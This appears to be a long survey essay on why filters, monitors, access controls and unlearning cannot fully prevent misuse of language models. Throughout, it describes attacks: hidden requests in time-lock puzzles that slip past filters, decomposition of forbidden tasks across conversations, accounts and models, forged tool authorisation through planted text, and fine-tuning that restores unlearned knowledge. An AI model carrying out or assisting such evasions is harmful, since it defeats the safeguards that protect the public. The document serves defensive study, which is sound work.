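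Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any program that writes innocent prompts with enough variety. For each such program, there is a second one, about as fast, that writes prompts containing hidden requests, and a model that carries out those requests. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart. The model almost always behaves exactly like an ordinary one on innocent prompts, so testing it with everyday questions would be unlikely to reveal that it carries out hidden requests.

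The premise that filters use much less computation than models is realistic. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) give the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion weights, far smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini. The size of the gap the theorem requires is less clear. In the formal version, if opening the puzzle takes t steps, the filter's running time must be well below t^ε, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a puzzle that takes a trillion steps to open would be guaranteed to defeat only filters that run for far fewer than a million steps. A much smaller gap could be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

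A provider could also pay for a stronger filter, up to a second copy of the model. Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and that anyone with such a filter might as well use it instead of the model. This is a good objection if nobody trusts the model, but it is less convincing if the developer broadly trusts its model and worries about its customers. That developer could use a second copy to check requests to the first, at roughly twice the running cost.

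Theorem 1 also assumes that the model would comply with the harmful request if someone made it openly. Once the model has solved the puzzle, it treats the hidden request much like an open one, so a model with effective refusal training would refuse. If the model does comply, it answers in ordinary language, which an output filter can read. The theorem therefore shows that an input filter that uses little compute can't be the only safeguard, but it doesn't show how well such a filter works as one of several.

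Theorem 4 deals with output filters. For every language model, there is a second model that runs about as fast and whose outputs are harmful by some measure. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. In this construction, the harm itself is inside a puzzle. The measure of harm represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

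The theorem therefore applies poorly to most misuse. A criminal who asks for a recipe needs one that a person can read, and a filter could in principle read it too. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build if harmful outputs are easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain groups of clients. The theorem applies better to that sort of harm, which may come to light only years later, than to instructions for a weapon.

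The models in both theorems are contrived. No developer would deliberately add a routine that searches every prompt for puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, and Ball and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior". They later replied that an outside body might impose a filter without seeing the model's weights. Such a filter would have to work for every model, so a single model that defeats all low-compute filters is enough to rule out a universal guarantee. But this doesn't show that low-compute filters fail on the models people actually use, and Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by saying it should apply to any filter-based system.

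Still, a general-purpose model doesn't need a special routine if users can ask it to decode things. Quanta Magazine also reports that researchers later demonstrated the weakness on several commercial systems, whose filters let through disguised requests that the models could decode. The formal construction is artificial, but real filters do run with less computing power than the models they protect.

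Both theorems apply only to filters that have no access to the model's internals. A probe, which reads the main model's internal calculations, can look for signs of the decoded request after the model has solved the puzzle, so it doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself. For the same reason, Ball and colleagues argue that auditors should have access to weights. But probes aren't necessarily reliable. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of the 2024 version of their analysis because internal signals are at best a proxy for what a text means, and attackers can try to fool a probe as they would any other classifier.

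### What a provider can enforce exactly

A simple filter can exactly enforce a finite list of permitted outputs, such as the bank assistant's 1,000 approved replies, but a powerful model could still leak information through its choice of reply. Glukhov and colleagues describe how to prevent this by also limiting users to a list of approved requests, so that they can't describe a code to the model. The provider can then record one answer for each request in advance, check all the answers, and replace the model with a lookup table.

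A less drastic version uses templates with blanks, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] about [topic]". The provider checks the fixed wording once, and a model only picks the template that fits. This covers many of an email assistant's routine tasks, but the guarantee applies only to the fixed wording, not to whatever goes into the blanks. Glukhov and colleagues also warn that checking every combination of requests and answers may be far too much work. Combinations matter because, as they argue separately, attackers can combine permitted answers into forbidden ones.

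Exact enforcement is possible in more cases for agents. A filter has to judge a program from its text before it runs, while a monitor can observe the program as it runs and stop it before its next action. According to Theorem 2 in the paper by Amer and colleagues, an exact monitor exists if and only if some procedure can always determine whether a sequence of actions breaks the policy. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, that procedure only has to compare each action with the list.

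A program might delete a hospital's records only if another program, P, finishes. No filter can classify all such programs correctly, but a monitor doesn't have to predict whether P will finish. It lets P run, forever if necessary, and stops the deleting program only if it attempts the deletion. This blocks every forbidden deletion without interrupting any harmless program.

This guarantee requires the monitor to detect every action and be able to stop it. A provider can arrange that in a sandbox on its own computers, provided the program can't affect the outside world in a way the monitor doesn't register as an action. The provider can't do so for a customer who copies the finished program and runs it at home.

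*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies a similar idea to the tools an agent can use. The system hides high-risk tools, such as those for sending email or transferring money, until the task requires them and a trusted source has authorised their use. While an agent is summarising a message, it has no tool for sending email, so it can't forward the message even if an attacker has planted an instruction to do so in the text. In tests with seven hosted models, the system eliminated the high-risk calls it was designed to prevent. When the researchers let attackers use planted text to forge the authorisation, the protection collapsed.

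Iyer and Babu also say that their system doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation. It protects an honest user from outsiders, but a dishonest user could approve the email. To restrict that user, the provider would have to keep control of authorisation. Even then, someone has to decide which tools count as high-risk, and a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others.

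A monitor also doesn't help when the harm lies in a message's content rather than the act of sending it. Amer and colleagues prove that if the forbidden event is the delivery of a certain kind of text, the monitor has to judge the text before delivery and so has the same limits as a filter. A provider that controls every connection from its sandbox can guarantee that an agent inside never connects to a hospital's network. It can't guarantee that a model never gives a customer instructions for growing a pathogen, because the monitor would only see the model sending text.

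## Harm built from permitted answers

A bank that wants customers to update their details and a criminal who wants their passwords may need exactly the same email. If a model writes it for both, no safeguard has failed, because nobody used a jailbreak and the filter's rules allow the text. An attacker can also split a forbidden task into individually permitted parts and combine the answers. Even a filter that classified every text correctly would stop neither attacker, and for some policies undecidability makes such a filter impossible.

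### One request, two purposes

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. To make a model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can create disinformation by asking for accurate summaries of true news stories and adding misleading context later.

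Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses defend against phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor make a few exceptions for material that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children.

Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without a person's consent as another exception, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. A developer can still block such images by refusing all nudity, which they think is a reasonable trade. Refusing all emails would not be a reasonable trade. So when a model lacks the context to tell harmful uses from harmless ones, the developer can still restrict it by refusing both, and for some subjects users lose little.

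Biology is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. Anthropic's retrained biology filter for Fable 5 shows that developers have many options between refusing a whole science and answering everything. But some questions on either side of the filter's boundary will always have both legitimate and harmful uses.

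In a reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) objects to the blanket claim and argues that some measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it. Both positions fit the phishing case. A model that refuses an explicit request for a phishing email stops a careless criminal, but not one who leaves out the purpose.

People also find disguised requests hard to judge. The user study in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) used seven requests worded like legitimate ones. Only 13.7 per cent of responses leaned towards refusing the request that would help with fraud, compared with 34.7 per cent for a cyberattack and 66.3 per cent for bomb-making, presumably because bombs are a more alarming subject. A filter built for this kind of attack blocked many of the requests, but the researchers didn't measure how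 many honest requests it would also block.

Probes have a similar limit. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on harmful requests and on harmless ones with matching wording, and describes the probes as detectors of risk, "not context adjudicators". A probe can detect that a conversation has reached a dangerous subject, but not why the person is asking, because that is a fact about the world outside the model.

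### Evidence that an attacker can copy

A safeguard could ask for more context, such as the user's job, the reason for the question or the earlier conversation, but an attacker can supply all of that too. In *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the model's ability to help separately from the evidence about how someone will use the help. They prove that if attackers can copy this evidence, no safeguard that relies on it can reduce the help they receive below a certain level while still giving honest users useful answers.

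A simple version of the argument shows where such a floor comes from. Let e stand for all the evidence a safeguard has when it decides, and a(e) for the probability that it allows an answer. Honest users arrive with different kinds of evidence, and U is the share of their requests that get an answer, which is the average of a(e) over those users. An attacker can choose which evidence to imitate and picks the kind that works best. The highest value of a(e) can't be lower than the average, so

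attacker's success = max a(e) ≥ U.

Suppose a third of honest users ask a question without context and get an answer half the time. Another third explain their profession and get an answer 90 per cent of the time. The rest have a long record of ordinary work and get an answer 98 per cent of the time. On average, honest users get an answer about 79 per cent of the time. An attacker who imitates the last group gets an answer 98 per cent of the time, more often than most honest users.

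Even a more sophisticated safeguard can't treat an attacker and an honest user differently if it receives the same evidence from both. Refusing at random doesn't help either, because it lowers both success rates. To limit attackers to a 1 per cent success rate, the provider would have to limit honest users to 1 per cent or less.

Wu and colleagues call the result a trilemma because a provider can have any two of useful capability, reliable safety and open access, but not all three. The bank assistant with 1,000 approved replies is safe and open to every customer, but it loses most of its usefulness. A chatbot that answers dual-use questions for anyone who explains them politely is useful and open, but not reliably safe. The remaining option is to keep capability and safety by restricting access to people who can show who they are.

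The floor depends on what the model releases, so a provider can lower it by answering less fully. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* suggests bounded explanations that leave out the actionable part. That could be enough for a chemistry student who wants to understand why a reaction is dangerous, but it doesn't help with the email, because the honest customer and the criminal want the same finished text.

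The premise that attackers can copy everything also holds only to a degree. Inventing a sentence about one's job takes almost no effort, while a convincing two-year record of laboratory work takes two years to build, unless the attacker buys someone else's account. Evidence that takes effort to fake raises K, the circumvention cost. The proof covers the case where that effort is negligible, as it is for most of what people type into a chat window.

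### Credentials

Wu and colleagues propose a trusted credential, meaning information that is both hard to copy and predictive of what the holder will do with the answer. A passport is hard to forge, but criminals have passports too, so checking one reveals little about purpose, though it does make the holder easier to prosecute. A claim to work on vaccines would predict a lot if it were true, but anyone can make it.

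In the simple version above, suppose a provider answers a class of questions only for people with a certain credential. If 80 per cent of the honest professionals have it and 5 per cent of attackers can get it, those percentages become the two groups' success rates. No amount of copyable evidence could make the two rates differ in this way. The floor disappears completely only if no attacker can get the credential, which is very hard to ensure because a corrupt employee of a real laboratory already has one.

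OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the restricted routes for security professionals, rely on the same principle. Wu and colleagues cite such deployed programmes as evidence that the problem is practical. These programmes give up some open access to get a better trade-off between the other two goals. How well this works depends on how often the wrong people get in and how many of the right people never apply.

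Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes how such a system could work. The model begins to answer, and a classifier assigns the answer to a risk category such as advanced virology. The system then checks whether the user has the credential for that category and stops the answer if not. Most subjects would need no credential. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, a third party would verify the user's work email address and ask the institution to confirm the affiliation. In borderline cases, the system would let the answer continue but log it for review.

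The scheme's main attraction is that classifying a request's subject is easier than guessing its purpose. The paper's title overstates what the scheme can do, though. Wybitul concedes that it raises problems of privacy and unequal access, and that false alarms will annoy users. An honest independent security researcher or scientist at a small institute may have nobody to vouch for them. The scheme also depends on the dangerous material being specialised, because no provider could ask for institutional proof before helping with an everyday task such as writing an email.

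Evidence other than a work email address is also possible. *πCreds* (2026) proposes credentials that an AI model infers from a person's private records at approved sources, such as bank transactions. Cryptography can guarantee that the model ran on those records, but not that its conclusion is true, because a dishonest applicant can arrange the records beforehand. The paper therefore measures security by what it would cost to change the underlying facts. Opening a bank account costs less than buying a house, so a claim that rests on owning a house is harder to fake. This is a circumvention cost that someone can at least try to estimate.

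### Splitting a task into permitted parts

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into permitted questions and combining the answers. For example, if a developer has restricted help with sourdough, a user could still ask how brewers keep wild yeast alive, how much water makes a firm dough and how hot an oven should be for a crisp crust. None of the answers is a sourdough recipe, and each has many other uses.

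In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues called such questions mosaic prompts. They described a forbidden text as a set of permitted pieces plus a structure for combining them. Every text can be broken down this way, if necessary into single letters, which any useful model must be able to print. A filter that checks one answer at a time has no access to the other pieces or the structure. The idea is older than language models. In a novel by Isaac Asimov, robots that are forbidden to harm people still bring about a poisoning, because each performs only one innocent-looking step.

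The letters example also shows the argument's limit, because someone who asks a model for the right letters in the right order must already have the text. Decomposition helps only an attacker who lacks the pieces but knows how they fit together, or can find that out elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues therefore accept that the risk has to be judged case by case. It is greatest where the plan is common knowledge but the parts take skill. A person who can't tell a working part from a faulty one, or doesn't know that a part is missing, gains much less.

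Real misuse is often built from permitted answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes fraudsters who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which thousands of honest applicants request every day.

An attacker can also divide the work between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) is the classic demonstration. In each of its 300 test cases, the goal was a working program with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, could write the programs but refused to add flaws. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, usually complied but wasn't skilled enough. Alone, neither succeeded more than about 3 per cent of the time, even when it did the work in two steps.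 Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time, with Claude doing the harder, harmless work of writing the program and Llama then adding the flaw.

This was the most striking pair. Mixtral, another open-weight model, managed 25 per cent alone and only 31 per cent with Claude's help. The researchers also used GPT-4 rather than security experts to grade the programs, and another model had written the questions. Grading errors probably can't explain a jump from 3 to 43 per cent, but the exact figures aren't very reliable, and all the models are now obsolete.

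The result complicates the comparison between K and K₀, which assumed that an attacker uses either this model or the outside option, because here the attacker uses both. A developer could test the models separately, find that its own refuses and that the open-weight alternatives are incompetent, and miss what they can do together. What they can do together can also change after launch, whenever somebody releases a better open-weight model.

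Brown and colleagues later tested decomposition on 50 multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because a weak model got them wrong and well-guarded models refused them. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3 per cent of the time, because it refused nearly everything. The best jailbreak they tried raised this to 18.7 per cent, and decomposition raised it to between 45 and 51 per cent, with at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per question. The weak model alone did about as well as random guessing, so the attacker gained less than the increase from 1.3 per cent suggests.

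With less guarded models, decomposition had no such advantage. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak scored 67 per cent and the best decomposition attack 66. An attacker has little reason to split up a request that the model will answer whole. As developers get better at blocking jailbreaks, decomposition should become the more attractive method, and further work on jailbreaks doesn't prevent it.

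Splitting a harmful project into smaller requests works better on some newer models than on others. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried two harmful projects on nine models. On average, the attack succeeded in 18.7 per cent of runs when the whole project was in one prompt, 26 per cent when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4 per cent when each part went to a fresh conversation. But splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied almost none of the harmful components however the request was presented. A model can refuse the parts as well as the whole if the parts are distinctive enough, but it will then also refuse people who want one of them for honest reasons.

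### Chains of permitted tools

Agents can cause harm by combining permitted actions. An office assistant that is allowed to read confidential files and send email can send a confidential file to an outsider, although both permissions are common. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to combine the actions here, since the tools may do it.

The steps can also be far apart. Isak and Dressman cite a benchmark in which coding agents produced exploitable code in 53 to 86 per cent of cases when someone spread the flaw over a series of harmless-looking work requests. AI reviewers approved about a quarter of the resulting changes.

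Providers have an advantage with tools that they lack with text, because if the whole chain runs on their computers, a monitor can record it and apply rules about sequences. For example, a rule could prevent an agent from sending anything outside the company after it has opened a confidential file. A monitor can enforce this exactly, like the lists of forbidden actions in the previous section. But the rule would also block harmless messages, such as one confirming a lunch reservation, and rules of this kind cover only the combinations that somebody anticipated.

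### Monitors that follow a conversation or an account

If harm builds up over many requests, a safeguard should do better by examining them together, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024. An account may contain hundreds of requests, which give a reviewer far more evidence than a single request. A reviewer can also work backwards from a past attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used text from the model.

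*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) supports this with about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, some of them decomposition attacks and some harmless. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78 per cent of the attacks while raising false alarms on 10 per cent of the harmless transcripts. A second monitor, which read the whole conversation so far, caught almost 96 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. The second monitor would also score a harmful transcript higher than a harmless one 96 per cent of the time.

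A false-positive rate of ten per cent is high. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in a million conversations are attacks. The monitor would flag about 96 of them, along with roughly 100,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alert in a thousand would be real. A provider might use such a monitor to choose conversations for a more careful check, but it couldn't close accounts based on an alert alone.

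Monitors also often raise the alarm at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each attack between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside that stretch in only 33 to 50 per cent of decomposition attacks. Most of the other alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early alarm may well prevent the attack, but it stops someone for doing something that honest users also do. The transcripts are synthetic, and the researchers say that good results on them are no evidence of how a monitor would perform against an attacker trying to evade it.

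An attacker can get round a monitor of this type by starting a new conversation. Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, addresses this by keeping one record for each user. It has a checklist of the components that experts think a given attack needs. After each conversation, an AI model ticks the components that the answers supplied. Ticks are never removed, and the system flags the user once enough components are ticked.

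For sourdough, the boxes might be a live culture, a dough and a baking method. A user who asks about yeast on Monday, football on Tuesday and ovens on Friday has checked two of the three boxes. Neither the football question nor ten more questions about yeast would change that count.

In a test with 336 cases, Magnet caught 75 per cent of the attacks, while a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 45 per cent. About 95 per cent of alerts were correct with either method, though the test contained a far higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic would. Most of the gain came from pooling a user's conversations rather than from the checklist, since a simpler method that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72 per cent. The checklist helped more when an attacker flooded the record with duplicates, which cut the simpler method's detection rate from 59 to 43 per cent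 while Magnet's stayed between 62 and 73.

Magnet can detect only attacks whose parts an expert has listed. It also relies on the attacker using a single account. Isak and Dressman note that an attacker could avoid detection by opening several.

### Attackers with many accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sends each part of a harmful task from an account that the provider can't connect to the others, then combines the answers on a private computer.

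Suppose three accounts ask for parts A, B and C, which together complete a forbidden task. The accounts might all belong to one attacker, or to three strangers who each need one part for honest work. The provider's records are identical in both cases, including the wording and times of the requests, so any safeguard that relies on those records will make the same decisions in both, and will either help the attacker or refuse the strangers. A more intelligent monitor would have the same problem, because it would still have no difference in the records to work from.

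Refusing a small share of requests does little to stop an attacker who splits a task into parts. Suppose a task needs four parts, the attacker's requests look just like honest ones, and the provider is willing to refuse 1 per cent of them. The attacker then gets all four parts with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent. If the attacker can retry each part once from a new account, and refusals are independent, the chance that a given part is refused both times is 1 in 10,000, and the attack succeeds 99.96 per cent of the time. Refusing more requests lowers the attacker's chance of success only slowly.

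| Share of these requests refused | Attack succeeds, one try per part | Attack succeeds, one retry per part |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99.96% |
| 10% | 66% | 96% |
| 25% | 32% | 77% |
| 50% | 6% | 32% |

A provider could spend its refusals more cleverly. Stopping an attack takes only one missing part, so the provider could concentrate on the part that honest users request least. Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible defence against a single attempt has a success rate for attackers of

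1 − B/D,

or zero if B is larger than D. B is the number of honest requests that the provider is prepared to refuse, and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task. If honest users request all four parts equally often, stopping every attack means refusing one part to everybody, which is 25 per cent of the requests. A budget of 1 per cent buys a twenty-fifth of that, and attackers still succeed 96 per cent of the time.

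The provider could also make a refusal permanent, so that an attacker couldn't get that part by asking again. But an honest user who rephrased the question would be refused too, and the provider still couldn't tell the two apart.

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues built 91 forbidden programming tasks. Commercial models refused each task as a whole, and an open-weight model without refusals couldn't complete it alone. The researchers split the tasks into 365 parts, about four each, and the protected service supplied every part when asked for it separately. They also gathered 11,393 matched benign requests, which asked for the same pieces of code in a harmless setting and required answers that passed the same tests.

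They then compared ten policies, ranging from no defence to one with a perfect list of which request supplied which part. A policy was acceptable if it refused no more than 1 per cent of the matched benign requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task the defences had never encountered, every acceptable policy let at least 99 per cent of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them at the second. Adjusting the thresholds afterwards to suit these tasks barely helped. Within the 1 per cent limit, the best result still let 96 per cent of attacks succeed, and stopping every attack required refusing 65 per cent of the matched benign requests.

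The monitors failed even though several of them could distinguish requests for a relevant part from ordinary traffic almost perfectly. The policy with the perfect list stopped every attack when it treated all users as one, but it also refused more than a fifth of the matched benign requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused none of those requests but stopped no attacks. Neither version had information about who would combine the answers. A hypothetical monitor with that information would stop every attack without refusing any honest requests.

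Some conditions favour the defender. When honest requests for the parts were scarce, with one for each attack request, the best acceptable monitor held attackers to a 40 per cent success rate on the first attempt, although this rose to 84 per cent by the fifth. The provider can also refuse newcomers if honest requests for a part keep coming from a familiar group of accounts and the attacker has to use a new one. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every attack limited to one attempt while blocking about 0.8 per cent of honest requests. Attackers' success rose to 37 per cent with two attempts and 92 per cent with sixteen.

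Repeated attempts also let an attacker learn. In simulations, an attacker who tracked only which requests the service allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for one who never changed approach. The provider learns nothing from the same record, because it never finds out whether a refusal stopped an attacker or a customer.

These figures describe only tasks already known to be divisible into parts. Sun and colleagues screened 491 tasks, found 262 whose parts worked and fit together, and kept the 91 that had enough matched benign requests. All are synthetic programming problems, and in programming small reusable parts are normal and millions of people ask for them. The parts of a laboratory procedure may be rarer, harder to assemble and easier to spot. Public data also doesn't show how often real attackers spread their work over several accounts.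 The proof is therefore firm, but the 99 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often an attacker who starts from an arbitrary harmful goal will succeed.

### Evidence that would change the result

The proof covers safeguards that use only the provider's own record of requests. Sun and colleagues list several kinds of evidence from outside that record, and the most direct is a reliable way to connect accounts that belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman suggest payment cards, device fingerprints and internet addresses, which are harder to get many of than user names. With good enough links, the provider can treat an attacker's many accounts as one, and a system like Magnet can examine their requests together. The links would also let the provider track honest customers more closely than many of them would like.

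A provider can also make new identities expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a verified account costs $500 on the black market. An attacker who uses a separate account for each of four parts pays $2,000, plus $500 for every retry from a new account. The attacker can still succeed, but the provider can now influence K and may be able to raise it above K₀. Limiting how many requests a new account can make has a similar effect, but it takes more of the attacker's time rather than money.

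Requiring credentials does more than make an account more expensive. If only verified biologists can ask about a certain technique, an attacker needs a verified biologist for every part in that category, and opening more ordinary accounts doesn't help. Wybitul expects access controls to prevent decomposition for this reason. They should do so when every useful part falls into a restricted category, but the cover letters in the job fraud would never fall into one, nor would most of the small programs in Sun and colleagues' collection.

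The last option is to control what happens to the answers. A provider could run the code its model writes in a sandbox and return only the results, so the customer never has the parts to combine. It could also authorise an agent for one project and limit it to the tools that project needs. Customers who want to own their code will dislike the sandbox and may go to a competitor.

An attacker can also split the task between companies, getting part A from one and part B from another. Neither company's records would then contain the whole task, however well each linked its accounts. To catch this attacker, providers would have to share information about their users. A downloaded model has no accounts to link or records to share, so any restriction has to limit what the model itself can answer.

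## Whether knowledge can be removed from a model

Further training can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so a developer who wants a lasting restriction has to remove the dangerous knowledge from the weights or prevent the model from learning it. No jailbreak can extract knowledge the model doesn't have. This is probably the best candidate for a complete restriction on a general-purpose model, but it works only if the knowledge is really absent.

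### Hidden, erased or never taught

Suppose a model can't explain how to bake sourdough. The knowledge may be hidden, still in the weights but blocked from reaching the answer. The developer may have erased it from the weights. Or the model may never have learned it, because the developer removed every text about sourdough before training.

All three models could give the same useless answer, so asking more questions may not tell them apart, but a little further training can. Someone who spoke French as a child usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it, and a model regains hidden knowledge in much the same way. The tester therefore gives the same training to the model being tested and to one that never learned the subject. If the tested model picks up the subject much faster, the knowledge was only hidden.

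If training the model on football reports brings the sourdough recipe back, the recipe must have been in the weights all along, because football reports don't contain it. Recovery after training on texts about baking is harder to interpret, since those texts may teach the recipe again.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a clean version of this test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model in both languages until their outputs were nearly identical. Judging by its behaviour, the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned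 it. The same happened with multiplication and division in models that did arithmetic.

A model can therefore behave exactly as if it had never learned something and still have most of the knowledge in its weights. The result also makes it harder to certify that a developer has erased something. Passing the relearning test shows only that the training testers tried did not restore the knowledge, and other texts or settings might restore more of it.

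A model can recover supposedly forgotten knowledge without further training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites research in which such knowledge returned after quantisation, which means storing the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Rounding the weights can't add facts to a model, so the knowledge must still have been there.

### How RMU works and what WMDP measures

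Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is one of the best-known unlearning methods. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. RMU changes the model's weights so that text about an unwanted subject produces meaningless activations partway through the model, while other text produces the same activations as before.

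The developer needs a set of texts on the unwanted subject and a set of ordinary texts. Training then minimises the sum

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖².

Here x is a text on the unwanted subject and y is an ordinary text. The activations at a chosen layer are h in the model being trained and h₀ in the original. The first term pushes the activations for x towards a random direction u, with strength c. The second term penalises any change in how the model represents y, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

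The random direction has to stay the same throughout training. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) chose a new direction at every step in a close relative of RMU, and the method removed almost no knowledge because the pushes partly cancelled each other. They also tested RMU itself on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. The model's score on questions about dangerous subjects fell from 54.4 to 26.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.4 to 55.3 per cent.

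In this set-up, RMU changes weights in only three early layers and leaves the many later layers untouched. It may therefore have made the knowledge harder to retrieve without removing it, even though these results look like successful removal.

The questions about dangerous subjects come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published with RMU in 2024. It includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options. Experts wrote the biology questions to cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but harmless to publish. WMDP also includes scientific papers for developers to use as the unwanted texts.

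WMDP measures whether a model can pick out facts. It doesn't test whether a model can plan an experiment, interpret a photograph of a failed one or operate laboratory software, all of which might matter more to an attacker. A model can also score well without knowing the facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gives 46 per cent on the biology questions. They discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, about a third of the set, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

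A high WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A low score is better evidence that something has changed, but a model whose knowledge is only hidden also scores low.

### How unlearned knowledge comes back

Researchers reversed unlearning within months of RMU's publication. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), recovered unlearned facts by training models on similar facts. Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), recovered unlearned knowledge with several kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited six studies as evidence that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

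Dang and colleagues tried the attacks of Łucki and colleagues on newer methods related to RMU. One of these, which like RMU pushes the activations in a random direction, had cut Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 63.9 to 26.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on just five of the unwanted texts brought the score back to 59 per cent, and fine-tuning on cybersecurity texts instead brought it back to 58.1 per cent. Five papers can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions on different topics, and texts about software don't teach virology, so most of that knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

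Training on five examples didn't always restore the knowledge. Dang and colleagues also made versions that push the model's activations in a meaningful direction, such as the one associated with truthful answers or with refusals. After training on five biology texts, the truthfulness version stayed at chance and the refusal version recovered only to 44.8 per cent. But another attack, which cancels the main difference between the altered model and the original, restored every version of this type to at least 62.5 per cent. A real attacker would rarely use this attack, because anyone who has the original model doesn't need to repair the altered one. Its success is still good evidence that the knowledge remained in the altered models, since cancelling a difference teaches a model nothing about biology. Dang and colleagues accept that their methods may only mask knowledge.

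Training on unrelated text from Wikipedia didn't restore the knowledge. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, training on Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguard. If unrelated text restores the knowledge, the developer had only hidden it, but the knowledge may still be there even when such training fails to restore it.

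Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on models that process images and text. They made a model forget the names that went with three celebrities' faces, then retrained it on either more pictures of the same kind or different but related ones. They conclude that many current methods hide knowledge instead of removing it.

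Some unlearned models do resist relearning, but Ataee and Triantafillou's work suggests a reason to be suspicious of them. Their framework, TRIAGE, estimates how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions on a given text, then compares these estimates before and after unlearning. It does this for the unwanted subject, for neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and for general text. A precise unlearning method should change the estimates a lot for the unwanted subject and very little elsewhere.

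Researchers used 12 methods to remove knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and then tried to reteach the removed material to 11 of the resulting models.

| What unlearning had done | Methods | Accuracy regained after retraining, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed the model's handling of the subject, but not of general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
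| Damaged the whole model | GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

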